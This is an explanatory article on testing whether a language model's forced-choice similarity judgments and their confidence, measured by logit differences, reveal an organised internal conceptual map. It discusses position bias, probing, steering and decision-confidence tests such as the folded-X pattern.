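# Whether Confidence Patterns in a Language Model's Choices Reveal an Organised Conceptual Structure

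## Forced choices, confidence and what an organised structure would mean

A language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. One way to study how it relates concepts is to make it choose between them. A researcher types "Is a violin more like a cello or a hammer? Answer with one word" and records the answer and how the model split its probability between the two words. The model might answer "cello" and give it nine times the probability of "hammer". A single result is not very informative, but thousands of them, over many words, constrain each other, and the researcher can try to use them to draw a map on which violin sits near cello and far from hammer. Whether an orderly map is evidence of organised concepts inside the model depends a good deal on what "organised" means.

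Psychologists call this kind of question a forced choice, because the respondent must pick from a fixed set of options. In free association, the respondent instead names whatever words a cue brings to mind. In *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025) gave 77 models with publicly downloadable weights questions almost identical to the violin question. They drew the objects from a list of 128, including lion, banjo and car, and collected 35,000 answers from each model.

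The task doesn't specify in what respect the things should be similar, so both models and people have to decide for themselves, and there is no answer key. *Cat, Rat, Meow* (Linhardt, Neuhäuser and colleagues, 2025) used word triples that human raters had already judged. When asked to pair "cat" with either "rat" or "meow", most raters chose "meow".

### From a question to a number

Software first splits a language model's input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. In a transformer, the standard design for large language models, the vectors then pass through a stack of layers, usually 12 to 96 or more according to the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025). Each layer mixes information from earlier tokens into each vector, so the vector for "bank" differs depending on whether the word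 follows "pond" or "loan".

The vector at a given layer and token is called a hidden state. Llama-3.1-8B, a mid-sized model from Meta used in much of this research, has 32 layers, so a question of twenty tokens yields 640 hidden states, each containing 4,096 numbers. None of them is *the* vector for "violin", so anyone comparing a model's hidden states with its answers has to pick a layer and a context first.

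At the last token the model multiplies its final vector by a large matrix and gets one raw score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities: raise e to the power of each logit, then divide by the total, so that everything is positive and adds up to one. For a token i with logit z(i),

p(i) = exp(z(i)) / Σ exp(z(j)),

where the sum runs over every token j in the vocabulary.

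For a forced choice, most of that vocabulary drops out. Divide the probability of "cello" by the probability of "hammer" and the sums cancel, which leaves exp(z(cello) − z(hammer)). The quantity inside the exponential is the logit difference. If "cello" has a logit of 14.2 and "hammer" 12.0, the difference is 2.2, exp(2.2) is about 9, and "cello" takes about nine tenths of the probability that the two words share:

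1 / (1 + exp(−2.2)) ≈ 0.90.

A difference of 0 between the two options' logits gives a two-way probability of 0.50, a difference of 1.1 gives 0.75, and a difference of 4.4 gives almost 0.99. The two-way probability leaves out all other tokens. If "cello" has a probability of 0.63 in the full distribution, "hammer" has 0.07 and other tokens share the remaining 0.30, the two-way probability of "cello" is 0.63 / (0.63 + 0.07) = 0.90.

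*The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) uses the logit difference in this way. The sign shows which option the model favours, and the size shows how strongly. The method also works for questions that aren't about similarity. In a later draft of their textbook, for example, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) classify the sentiment of a sentence by comparing the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" as the next token.

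A model that picks "cello" with probability 0.51 gives the same answer as one that picks it with probability 0.99, and only the probabilities show how much stronger the second preference is. "Confidence" here means how strongly the output probabilities favour the chosen option. Kumaran and colleagues use the word more narrowly, for an estimate of whether one's own answer is correct, and the violin question has no correct answer in that sense. A strong preference may also have little to do with violins, since some of it can be position bias, a preference for an option because of its label or its place in the list.

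### Similarity as distance

To get from probabilities to a map, researchers represent the similarity of two things as their closeness in a space. The idea comes from psychology, and Roger Shepard gave it its best-known form in 1987. A bird that has eaten one worm and then meets a slightly different one may treat the second like the first. Shepard proposed that the likelihood of this falls exponentially with the distance between the two worms in a "psychological space", steeply at first and then more gently.

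Shepard and Kannappan (1990), in *Connectionist Implementation of a Theory of Generalization*, restate the reasoning. The bird assumes that the first worm belongs to some "consequential region" of the space, a set of things that share the consequence that matters, such as being edible. It doesn't know the region's location, size or shape, but a point further from the first worm is less likely to fall inside the same region. In one dimension, the region is an interval of length s, with the first worm at a random point inside it. The chance that the interval also covers a worm at distance d is 1 − d/s, or zero if d is larger than s. Averaging over the possible lengths gives a curve that drops fast and then flattens. If the lengths follow the density μ²s·exp(−μs), the curve is exactly exp(−μd).

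This fits softmax well. Suppose a respondent picks each option with probability proportional to its similarity to the cue, and similarity is exp(−distance). Then the log of the ratio between the two probabilities is the difference between the two distances, so a logit difference of 2.2 means that hammer is 2.2 units further from violin than cello is. But this assumes that the model's logits behave like negative distances, which softmax doesn't require. Softmax only makes the probabilities proportional to the exponentials of the logits.

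*Generalization, similarity, and Bayesian inference* points out that Shepard's law originally covered only generalisation from one example to one new case. The law was also limited to things that can be treated as points in a continuous space. Chater and Vitányi (2018), in *The Generalized Universal Law of Generalization*, doubt that Euclidean distance suits complex stimuli, though they derive the exponential law without it. Word meanings are surely complex stimuli, so a failure to fit them into a Euclidean space with a few dimensions would not show that they lack structure.

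Gärdenfors (2000), in *Conceptual Spaces*, built a general theory of concepts on the same picture. A conceptual space has dimensions along which things can vary, such as hue or weight, and a concept is a region of the space. Not just any region will do. It should be convex, meaning that if two points belong to it then so does every point on the straight line between them. Two shades of red with a green halfway between them would not make a natural property. (Strictly, as Hernández Conde sets out in *A case against convexity in conceptual spaces*, Gärdenfors asks for convexity in simple properties like red and treats a concept as a bundle of properties. Hernández Conde argues against the requirement.)

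In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) apply the scheme to language models, using emotions such as happiness and fear as the concepts. They have a model rate how sad a story is from 0 to 10, then average the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model gives each one. The map therefore reflects the model's confidence as well as its answer.

In the violin example, the theory gives "orderly" a testable meaning, which is that the string instruments should occupy one region with no hammers inside it.

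### Three claims about structure

"Organised internal conceptual structure" can mean three claims, each stronger than the last. The first is that a compact map can summarise the model's choices. The second is that the model's hidden states contain a matching map. The third is that this internal map helps produce the choices.

There may not even be a compact map that fits a model's choices. Suppose a model pairs violin with cello over guitar, guitar with violin over cello, and cello with guitar over violin. Each answer sounds reasonable alone, but together they require the violin–cello distance to be shorter than violin–guitar, violin–guitar to be shorter than guitar–cello, and guitar–cello to be shorter than violin–cello. No map can satisfy all three requirements, whatever its number of dimensions.

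The evidence for a compact map therefore comes from fitting one to some of the choices, by multidimensional scaling or a similar method, and seeing how well it predicts the rest. Studdiford and colleagues gave each of their 128 objects a position in 30 dimensions. That makes 3,840 numbers, far fewer than the million or so possible questions about the objects (128 cues, each with 8,001 possible pairs of options). They held back 20% of the answers to check the fit.

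How accurate a prediction has to be depends on how noisy the choices are. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) describes a three-dimensional map, fitted to 90% of some 3,600 human judgments, that predicted 75% of the remaining ones. People agreed with each other no more often than that, so 75% is a good result. *Evaluating Steering Techniques using Human Similarity Judgments* (2025) summarises earlier work as finding that human conceptual structures stay consistent across cultures, while those of language models vary with the task. A compact map fitted to a model's answers to one kind of question may therefore not apply to its answers to other kinds.

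None of this shows how the model is organised internally. A table with a million rows, one per question, and answers copied from a map would pass every test of prediction without containing a map. Real networks are not lookup tables, but *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) proposes that they may have a less extreme version of this gap between outputs and internal structure. On its "fractured entangled representation" hypothesis, a network whose outputs look tidy may still have several separate mechanisms for the same function instead of a single, reused understanding of a concept, and these mechanisms may interfere with unrelated ones.

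A claim about hidden states needs evidence from hidden states. The researcher extracts the hidden states for the same words, measures the distances between them, and checks whether words that are close together in the forced-choice map are also close together in the hidden-state map. *From Associations to Activations* (Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) did this for eight models and 5,000 nouns. The average correlation between the two maps was .43, a clear but partial match.

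A model's hidden states can also be better organised than its choices. In Linhardt and colleagues' tests, the hidden states of the very small model Qwen-2.5-0.5B agreed with the human majority on 80% of word triples at the best layer. Its written answers agreed on 44%, below the 50% expected from guessing, so they did not make use of whatever the hidden states contained.

Even a perfect match would not show whether the model uses the map. Llama-3.1-8B's hidden states for the months form a circle, but Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that the model answers "what month is six months after August?" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 into February in later layers. It does the addition with the same machinery that it uses for ordinary sums, rather than by stepping round the circle. When the researchers copied the relevant part of the hidden state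 from a months question into a plain addition problem, the model gave the predicted sum in over 60% of cases (sometimes with a stray 100 added) and never gave a month.

To show that a map helps produce the model's choices, researchers have to intervene on it. They do this by steering, which means changing hidden states during a run and seeing how the output changes. If the map does help produce the choices, moving a hidden state from violin towards drum should shift them as the map predicts, and an equally large push in a random direction should not.

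Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, found that moving a late hidden state along the loop of weekdays in the same Llama model moved the output probabilities through the days in order. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, intervened at a much earlier layer and found that the output changed in steps, as if there were seven separate states and nothing meaningful in between. Both results show that the hidden states affect the output, but they differ on how much of the loop is real. The claim that "the model uses the map" is too vague to settle this unless it specifies a layer and which features of the map are supposed to matter.

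Many developers sell access to a model's answers but keep its weights and hidden states private. The difference between the three claims matters most for these models, because outsiders can test whether the choices fit a compact map but cannot directly test either of the stronger claims. Schiekiera and colleagues suggest checking the method on open models, where its results can be compared with the hidden states, and then applying it to closed ones. Their version needs only the words a model returns, not the probabilities.

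The plan is reasonable but has an obvious weakness. The eight models had between 7 and 14 billion parameters, and Linhardt and colleagues found that how closely a model's answers match its hidden states depends on its size. The correlation in a much larger closed model might be higher or lower than .43, and we couldn't tell which from the choices alone.

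## Setting the choices and reading the confidence

A map can only show the items that the researcher asks about, so the first decision is which items to include. Schiekiera and colleagues wanted broad coverage of English, so they took the nouns from a word-frequency lexicon, merged forms like "dog" and "dogs", and kept the 5,000 most frequent nouns that had 50 example sentences in a large collection of web text. Cacioli (2026), in *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*, asked a much narrower question, whether models treat the step from one digit to two as a boundary between categories. The whole numbers from 4 to 20 were enough for that, with 11 to 19 as a control because there is no such boundary at 15.

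In a broad list, most pairs of nouns are unrelated. Suppose 1% of the nouns have some connection with "violin". A question that offers two random nouns will then include a connected one about 2% of the time. In the other questions, the model might have to decide whether a violin is more like a tax or an elbow. Neither its answer nor the probability of that answer helps much in placing "violin" on a map of concepts.

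### Formats

Longer lists of options are more likely to include a word connected to the cue. With 16 random nouns, the chance of at least one connected word rises to about 15%. Schiekiera and colleagues showed each cue with 16 candidates and had the model pick exactly two. They shuffled the other 4,999 nouns and divided them into sets, so 313 questions covered all of them for one cue. Asking about every possible pair of options for every cue would take 62 billion questions.

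Each answer picks two words over 14 others, which gives 28 comparisons. But each candidate appears with a given cue in only one set, so whether the model picks it depends on the other words in that set. When the cue is "violin", the model may reject "guitar" because "cello" and "fiddle" happened to be in the same set.

In an odd-one-out question, the model picks the item least like the other two. If it picks "hammer" from violin, cello and hammer, then violin and cello are closer to each other than either is to hammer. This one answer gives two comparisons, while the violin question in the previous section gives only one.

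| Format | Example | Questions for 128 items | Yield of one answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cue and two options | Is a violin more like a cello or a hammer? | 1,024,128 for every combination | One comparison |
| Odd one out of three | Which is least like the others: violin, cello, hammer? | 341,376 for every combination | Two comparisons |
| Choose 2 of 16 | Which two of these words are most related to "violin"? | 1,024 to show each cue every other item once | Up to 28 comparisons |
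| Rating of a pair | How similar are a violin and a cello, from 0 to 10? | 8,128, one per pair | One number |

Ratings look simple, but they are easy to read badly. If the model gives probability 0.2 to a rating of 6, 0.5 to 7 and 0.3 to 8, the most likely answer is 7. The probability-weighted mean is

0.2 × 6 + 0.5 × 7 + 0.3 × 8 = 7.1,

which also uses the model's lean towards 8 over 6. Bigelow and colleagues compute this mean and divide it by 10, so that 7.1 becomes 0.71. The spread is worth keeping too. Here the standard deviation is 0.7, but a model that gave 0.71 to a rating of 10 and 0.29 to a rating of 0 would have the same mean of 7.1 and a completely different opinion.

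The calculation can go wrong in two ways. First, if the model gives a tenth of its probability to something other than a number, the raw sum falls from 7.1 to about 6.4, so the researcher should rescale the probabilities of the eleven ratings to add up to one before summing. Second, Cacioli reports that the Gemma and Qwen models split two-digit numbers into two tokens, while Llama-3 has a single token for 10. On Gemma or Qwen, a rating of 10 therefore starts with the same token as a rating of 1, and a researcher who reads only the first token will mistake a 10 for a 1. A scale from 0 to 9 avoids this problem.

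### Three ways to measure confidence

The logit difference is the most direct measure. Providers that release probabilities usually release their natural logarithms, or logprobs. As Google's *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* explains, a logprob closer to 0 means higher confidence. Subtracting one option's logprob from another's gives the logit difference. With the earlier probabilities of 0.63 for "cello" and 0.07 for "hammer", the logprobs are −0.46 and −2.66, and the difference is 2.2 again.

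One run of the model gives the confidence value, with no sampling error. Cacioli uses the size of this value in place of human reaction time in 900 questions about which of two numbers is larger. People tend to answer easy comparisons faster, but a model does the same amount of computation for a one-token answer whether the question is easy or hard, so its speed doesn't indicate difficulty.

Without access to probabilities, a researcher can ask the same question many times and count the answers. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), a test of reasoning models on the American law school entrance exam, collected five answers per question and reported how often all five agreed. Five answers are enough to spot an unstable choice but too few to measure a preference. A model that favours "cello" with probability 0.9 will give five identical answers 59% of the time, and one that favours it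 with probability 0.99 will do so 95% of the time, so a unanimous result is compatible with either. Estimating a probability of 0.65 with a standard error of five percentage points takes about 90 samples. Schiekiera and colleagues asked each model more than 1.5 million forced-choice questions, which is probably too many to repeat 90 times each.

The sampling temperature also affects the frequencies, because it divides every logit before softmax. At a temperature of 1, the frequencies approach the model's own probabilities. At 0.5, the difference of 2.2 becomes 4.4, and "cello" turns up 99% of the time instead of 90%. At 0, the model always gives the most probable answer, so repeating the question adds no information.

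For a model that answers immediately at a temperature of 1, the probabilities implied by the logit difference should match the answer frequencies to within sampling error. A larger gap is a sign that the researcher is reading the wrong token, but a single contrary answer is not. *Agree to Disagree?* (2025), a study of how to test models for misgendering, derives a minimum rate of disagreement between evaluations based on probabilities and those based on generated text. This rate depends on how dominant the most likely token is. If "cello" has a two-way probability of 0.65, 35% of single answers will name the other option even when the measurement is correct.

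When a model reasons before it answers, however, the logit difference measures how firmly the answer follows from that particular piece of reasoning. Suppose such a model concludes "cello" in 65 runs out of 100 and "hammer" in the other 35. The reasoning settles the choice before the model writes its answer, so the final token may have a probability of 0.99 in every run, and only repeated sampling reveals the 65% rate.

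The third measure is stated confidence, which we get by asking the model how sure it is. This requires one extra question and works with any model. But the reply is text like any other, and softmax does not guarantee that a stated 95% matches a two-way probability of 0.95. On similarity questions, it is also unclear what the number should refer to. It could be how much closer cello is than hammer, or how many people would agree. For building a map, the logit difference seems the better measure where it is available, though the next section considers whether its size tracks evidence.

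### Who can see the probabilities

With downloadable models, the researcher can read every logit. The large closed providers offer much less in late 2026.

OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove logprobs from any request unless they set the reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna have that setting. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't, so they give no token probabilities. OpenAI's earlier *Using GPT-5.4* says that requesting logprobs with reasoning switched on produces an error.

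The logprobs feature did not always work, even where it was officially allowed. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, users reported that GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 returned the logprob of the token they had written but gave a server error when asked for two or more alternatives. One user later got 20 alternatives from GPT-5.4, but still got an error from GPT-5.4-mini. This is a serious fault for a forced choice, which needs the probabilities of both options. A workaround is to repeat the question until the model writes the other option, but this can take a long time if the preference is strong. Enforcing a fixed answer format is the obvious way to hold a model to the listed options, but another user reported, in *GPT-5.1/5.2*, that doing so made the list of logprobs come back empty.

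Google has stopped supplying logprobs for at least one generation of Gemini. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, a post on Google's developer forum, J_Kvt reported that Gemini 2.5 Flash returned them and the newer models didn't. The reply was that this is intended for all 3.X models.

Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* describes the layer that lets software written for OpenAI's interface call Claude. The layer ignores requests for logprobs, so a script will run without an error but return no probabilities. It also allows only one answer per request, so 90 samples take 90 requests.

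So for several of these models, repeated sampling is the only way to measure the strength of a preference. On OpenAI's models, researchers have to switch reasoning off to get logprobs, which may make the next problem worse.

### Position bias

Suppose we ask a model whether a fox is more like (A) a cat or (B) a dog, and the logit of A is 1.8 higher than the logit of B. On its own, this suggests a probability of 0.86 for "cat". If we then swap the options, so that "cat" is B, the logit of A is still higher, by 0.6. The model has chosen A both times, which means "cat" the first time and "dog" the second.

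Suppose that each result is the sum of a preference for "cat", s, and a bias towards A, b. In the first order the two pull in the same direction, and in the second they pull against each other:

s + b = 1.8

−s + b = 0.6

Adding the equations gives b = 1.2, and subtracting them gives s = 0.6. The model prefers "cat", but only with probability 0.65, and the bias towards A is twice as strong as the preference. Psychologists call swapping the order in this way counterbalancing.

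With only one written answer per order, a researcher would see each animal chosen once and would have to call it a tie. Many samples per order would let the researcher recover the preference, but the method of averaging matters. In one of the tasks, Cacioli averages the probabilities from the two orders. In the fox example, "cat" has a probability of 0.86 in the first order and 0.35 in the second, so the average is 0.61, slightly below the 0.65 expected without order bias. With a bias of 4 instead of 1.2, the average would be 0.51, which is almost a tie. It is safer to convert each probability p to log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), and average those. This fails if one option never appears in the samples, because the log odds are then infinite.

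The calculation also assumes that the bias adds the same amount whichever option is in place A. A researcher can't check this from a single question, but can compare b across many. If b is close to 1.2 for nearly all of them, the assumption looks reasonable. If b ranges from −1 to 3, it depends on the content of the questions, and the estimates of s are less reliable.

*On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) moved the correct answer to each position in about 14,000 four-option exam questions and compared the models' accuracy. When the models answered directly, the gap between the best and worst positions was 15.3 percentage points for the small Qwen3-1.7B, 3.6 for GPT-5.2 and 1.6 for DeepSeek-V3.2. The paper concludes that larger models have less position bias, but its figures do not always fit that pattern. The gap was 12.1 points for Qwen3-235B and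 6.6 for Qwen3-8B, a model about thirty times smaller.

Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt narrowed the gap for most of the models, to 2.7 points for Qwen3-235B and 1.5 for DeepSeek-V4. It made no difference to GPT-5.2 in English. In Chinese, GPT-5.2 had a gap of 20.8 points with the phrase added.

These figures probably understate the effect of bias on similarity questions. On an exam question, the model may favour the right answer by a logit difference of 6, so a bias of 1.2 will not change its choice. The interesting choices in similarity questions are often closer, and in the fox example the same bias flipped the answer.

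The direction of the bias varies from model to model. *SCOPE* (2025) found that ChatGPT and Llama models tended to pick the first of four options, while Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro tended to pick the last. Those models are old now, but their differences show that a correction worked out on one model can't be carried over to another.

Researchers also disagree about the cause. A model may favour the letter A itself, perhaps because "A" is a common token, or it may favour whichever option comes first. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025), which found that some models avoid D, acknowledges that moving the correct answer to different positions cannot separate these two explanations. *GYROval* (2026) reviews work on both sides and describes the size of the bias as well established but its direction as disputed. One study it cites found that 43 models preferred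 "A" even when the order of the options was random.

To separate the effect of the letter from the effect of position, a researcher can also print the labels in reverse, with (B) above (A). In the fox example, suppose that "cat" leads by 0.0 when it comes first with the label B, and by 1.2 when it comes second with the label A. Then the letter A adds 0.9 and first place adds 0.3, which together make up the original bias of 1.2. This step is optional for a map, because swapping the options cancels both effects at once.

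Three options can be listed in six orders, and sixteen in about 21 trillion. Rotating a list of sixteen so that each option appears once in each position needs only sixteen orders. Schiekiera and colleagues used a single random shuffle per cue, which spreads position bias over all the words. The bias then adds noise to the map but shouldn't pull any particular word towards another.

### Competing wordings and misleading first tokens

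Dropping the labels and letting the model answer with the word itself is an easy way to remove label bias. The order of the options can still matter, though, and one answer can now be written in several ways. The probability of choosing the cello, for example, may be split among "cello", "Cello" and "violoncello".

Suppose the model gives 0.30 to "cello", 0.25 to "Cello", 0.28 to "hammer" and 0.02 to "Hammer". Comparing only the lower-case words gives "cello" a two-way probability of 0.52, almost a tie. Adding up the spellings gives 0.55 for cello and 0.30 for hammer, which raises cello's two-way probability to 0.65. A low total for the listed options is a warning sign. Here the lower-case words add up to only 0.58, so the researcher should find out where the other 0.42 went before interpreting the difference.

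Options can also share a first token. If the software splits "butterfly" into "butter" and "fly", the first token can't distinguish it from "butter". The researcher can multiply the probabilities of all the tokens in each word, but long words then tend to score lower because they have more factors. Letter labels avoid this. They introduce a bias that swapping can cancel, whereas with words the researcher has to track down competition between spellings case by case.

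Labelled options can also give misleading probabilities. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) describes two ways in which the first token can mislead. A model may begin "I believe the answer is A", where the first token is not one of the options. Or it may begin "A possible answer could be C", where the first token matches label A but the answer is C. The second case is worse because the total probability of the listed options looks normal, so the error is easy to miss. The paper's remedy is to write the opening of the model's answer, for example "The answer is", and read the probabilities of the next token.

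The best-known measurements of this mismatch are from 2024 and are now out of date. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) found in *My Answer is C* that first-token probabilities and written answers disagreed even when the prompt told the model to start with an option letter. In *Look at the Text* (2024), the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-7B scored 30.2% on an exam benchmark by its first tokens and 50.8% by its written answers, while a Mistral model of the same size scored 53.2% and 53.6%. The size of the error evidently depended on the model, so there is little point in looking for a general correction. Comparing a few hundred written answers with the options that had the highest first-token probability will show whether a given model has the problem.

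Reading only the written answers also has a drawback, because some of them are unusable. When a model chose a word that wasn't on the list, Schiekiera and colleagues sent a repair prompt and tried again, up to five times. They obtained 97.5% of the choices they wanted, but the repaired answers came from a slightly different prompt than the rest.

### The wording of the question

Li and colleagues also tried putting five solved examples before each question. Examples can teach a model the answer format, but here they widened the gap between positions on the same exam questions, from 15.3 to 56.9 points for Qwen3-1.7B and from 1.6 to 10.1 for DeepSeek-V3.2. This may have happened because the correct letters in the examples were unevenly distributed and the models picked up the pattern.

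According to *GYROval*, neither warning the model that the options are in random order nor asking it to reason step by step eliminates the bias.

Other changes of wording alter the question itself. Schiekiera and colleagues asked for the words most related to the cue, whereas the violin question is about which thing is more similar. A leash, for example, is closely related to a dog but not similar to one. Maps built from these two questions should therefore differ, and the difference wouldn't show that the model is inconsistent.

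A researcher can measure the effect of phrasing by asking each question in several ways that mean the same thing. Suppose four versions of the fox question, each counterbalanced, give preferences for "cat" of 0.6, 0.9, −0.2 and 0.7. The mean is 0.5, but one version reverses the choice. Counting the four results as independent questions would overstate the amount of data. It is better to treat the spread between them as the margin of error for that one comparison. Here the spread is wide enough that a map could reasonably place the fox on either side.

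## Checking whether the confidence tracks evidence

Swapping the options removes the order effect from a logit difference, but the difference may still reflect things unrelated to foxes. "Dog" may be a more common word than "cat", or an earlier sentence in the prompt may have mentioned a kennel. So the 0.6 left over in the fox example could measure the evidence that a fox is more like a cat. Or it could be a preference score, the sum of everything in the prompt that makes one token more likely than the other, including that evidence.

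Kumaran and colleagues used a test from neuroscience, where researchers want to recognise confidence in animals that can't report it. They needed a stricter test than checking that confident answers are right more often, because a preference score that includes some evidence would also pass that check.

### Evidence plus noise

The theory behind the test is called statistical decision confidence. Each question has a true strength of evidence, Δ, which is positive if it favours option A and negative if it favours B. The decision-maker has no direct access to Δ, only to a hidden variable

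d = Δ + ε,

where ε is noise. The sign of d gives the choice, and its size fixes the chance that the choice is right.

Suppose Δ is either +1 or −1, equally often, and the noise follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The odds that A is right are then the ratio of two bell curves at the observed d:

exp(−(d − 1)²/2) / exp(−(d + 1)²/2) = exp(2d).

If d is 1.1, the log odds are 2.2 and the chance that A is right is 0.90. If d is 0.1, the chance is 0.55. Once we know d, nothing else about the question affects this chance. The violin question also had a logit difference of 2.2, but we can't read that number the same way until someone shows that a logit difference behaves like d.

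Hangya, Sanders and Kepecs proved in *A mathematical framework for statistical decision confidence* that confidence defined this way equals accuracy whatever the shape of the noise, so 80% of choices made with confidence 0.8 are right. They also proved that confidence helps predict accuracy even among equally difficult questions, as long as the noise affects which choices are right.

The theory's least obvious prediction is about mistakes. Suppose that A is the right answer and Δ is 2. The model only gets this wrong if the noise falls below −2. Noise that large is rare, and when it does occur it usually goes only a little past −2, so d ends up just below zero. Mistakes on easy questions should therefore be hesitant ones. With the same bell curve as before, the averages are:

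| Strength of evidence | Share of wrong choices | Average size of d when right | Average size of d when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 16% | 1.29 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 2% | 2.06 | 0.37 |

On a graph, the last two columns start at the same point, then one rises and the other falls. Psychologists call this pattern the folded-X. Sanders, Hangya and Kepecs (2016) applied the idea to people's own confidence reports in *Signatures of a Statistical Computation in the Human Sense of Confidence*.

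The proof of the falling branch assumes that the decision-maker can tell how hard each question is only through d. This assumption matters for one of the results below.

### Pictures with a known answer

To use the theory, a researcher has to know Δ. Kumaran and colleagues mostly used pictures. In one task, the model saw two patches of visual noise and picked the one with the higher contrast, so Δ was the difference in contrast. In another, it picked the larger of two circles. In a third, it judged whether a rounded square was more angular or more round.

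Three small open models (Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Gemma 3 12B and Gemma 4 12B) answered immediately, while a preview of Gemini 3 Flash reasoned first. Since a finished chain of reasoning pushes the answer's probability close to 1, the researchers cut off Gemini's reasoning at 90% of its length and read the logits at that point.

A person who looks at the same picture twice gets a slightly different impression each time. These models produce identical logits for identical pictures, so there is no noise term ε. Kumaran and colleagues replaced it by making many pictures with the same Δ and varying details that shouldn't matter, such as the exact speckle in the patches or the position of a circle, which moved by up to six pixels. These changes can serve as noise if they raise and lower the model's internal evidence.

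They then looked for four signatures, from the weakest to the strictest:

1. The model chooses A more often as Δ increases.
2. The logit difference, with its sign, increases with Δ.
3. Among pictures of equal strength, choices with a larger logit difference are right more often.
4. The size of the logit difference follows the folded-X.

Passing the first two tests shows only that the evidence affects the logits. The fixed-strength test and the folded-X are harder to pass because they depend, respectively, on how the logit difference varies when Δ is fixed and how it varies when the model is wrong.

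Qwen passed all four checks on all three tasks. On the contrast task, the logit difference rose by 8.08 per unit of contrast difference on correct answers and fell by 1.11 on errors. Increasing the contrast difference from 0.1 to 0.3 therefore raised the logit difference by about 1.6 when Qwen was right and lowered it by only about 0.2 when it was wrong.

In the fixed-strength test, the coefficient on the logit difference was 4.12, so an increase of 0.1 in that difference multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 1.5. Part of this effect could come from small differences in difficulty between pictures in the same bin, because the researchers sorted the pictures into only four bins of strength. But the logit difference also improved predictions when the statistical model included the exact strength. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly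 chosen wrong one, with 0.5 for a useless score. Strength alone reached an AUROC of 0.864, and adding the logit difference raised it to 0.926.

The other models mostly gave the same results. On the contrast task, the error branch for Gemma 3 was flat instead of falling. The researchers left out Gemma 4's size task because the model got only 50.9% right.

The size task also shows that a model can pass these tests despite a large bias. When the two circles were the same size, Qwen answered "BELOW" only about 12.5% of the time, and the lower circle's radius had to be about 6% larger before the two answers were equally likely. Qwen still passed the fixed-strength test and showed a clear folded-X (slopes of +7.21 and −3.70). The tests check whether the logit difference changes with the evidence, which it can do even with a constant bias towards "ABOVE", so they can't replace counterbalancing.

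### From pictures to memory

Judging contrast is very different from comparing a violin with a cello. The paper's closest task to the instrument comparison is a text question about which of two cities has the larger population. Δ is the base-2 logarithm of the population ratio, so it increases by one each time the ratio doubles. The noise comes from variation in how well the model remembers each city.

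Qwen was right on only 61.8% of 50,000 pairs, yet it showed the folded-X, with slopes of +0.304 and −0.145. Gemma 3 showed a sharper one, with slopes of +0.678 and −0.589. These results are the best evidence in the paper that the pattern isn't peculiar to vision. But Qwen's logit difference was a poor guide to whether any single answer was right, with an AUROC of 0.59. A map built from such answers would need a lot of them, because the evidence is visible only in averages.

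### Where the full pattern fails

Kumaran and colleagues also used CLEVR, a set of computer-generated scenes with questions such as whether there are as many objects of one kind as of another. They made the questions harder by blurring the pictures. The logit difference still helped predict which answers were right, raising AUROC by 0.029 to 0.072 over blur alone. But the folded-X did not appear, because confidence on errors stayed roughly flat for both Qwen and Gemini as the pictures got clearer, and rose on Qwen's counting task.

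The paper doesn't treat this as a failure of the theory. Blur removes information without favouring either answer, so it isn't a Δ, and nobody knows how it affects d. Unless that effect is known, the theory doesn't predict a folded-X.

Work on human confidence gives this argument some support. Rausch and Zehetleitner (2019), in *The folded X-pattern is not necessarily a statistical signature of decision confidence*, give the example of a driver trying to read a traffic light in heavy rain. The driver can see the rain, and should be less sure of the light because of it. In simulations where the observer could sense the difficulty, optimal confidence rose as the stimulus became clearer, both for correct choices and for errors.

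Xue, Fung and Rahnev, in *Stimulus reliability but not boundary distance manipulations violate the folded-X pattern*, found the same split in an experiment with 78 people. Confidence followed the folded-X when the researchers made the task easier by increasing the tilt people had to judge, but it rose on errors too when they increased the contrast or made the moving dots more coherent. Blur is more like low contrast than like a small tilt.

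But the artificial neural networks that Xue and colleagues trained on the same tasks showed a folded-X in both cases. So the explanation that works for people may not work for Qwen, and the CLEVR result is better treated as unexplained. A logit difference on a complicated question may not mean the same thing as one on the contrast task.

### What the folded-X leaves open

Several different calculations can produce the folded-X pattern. In *Using artificial neural networks to reveal the human confidence computation*, Shekhar, Fung and colleagues (2025) applied seven confidence formulas to a network that recognises handwritten digits. Some used raw evidence and others used probabilities, and nearly all produced the pattern. The formula that best matched 60 people's confidence was the difference in raw evidence between the top two options, which is similar to a logit difference.

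Kumaran and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell from their tests whether the logit difference is a transformed probability of being right or just raw evidence. To find out, a researcher would have to change the reliability of the evidence separately from its strength. If the logit difference already accounts for reliability, a difference of 2.2 should go with the same accuracy on clear pictures as on murky ones. If it is raw evidence, accuracy at 2.2 should be lower on the murky ones.

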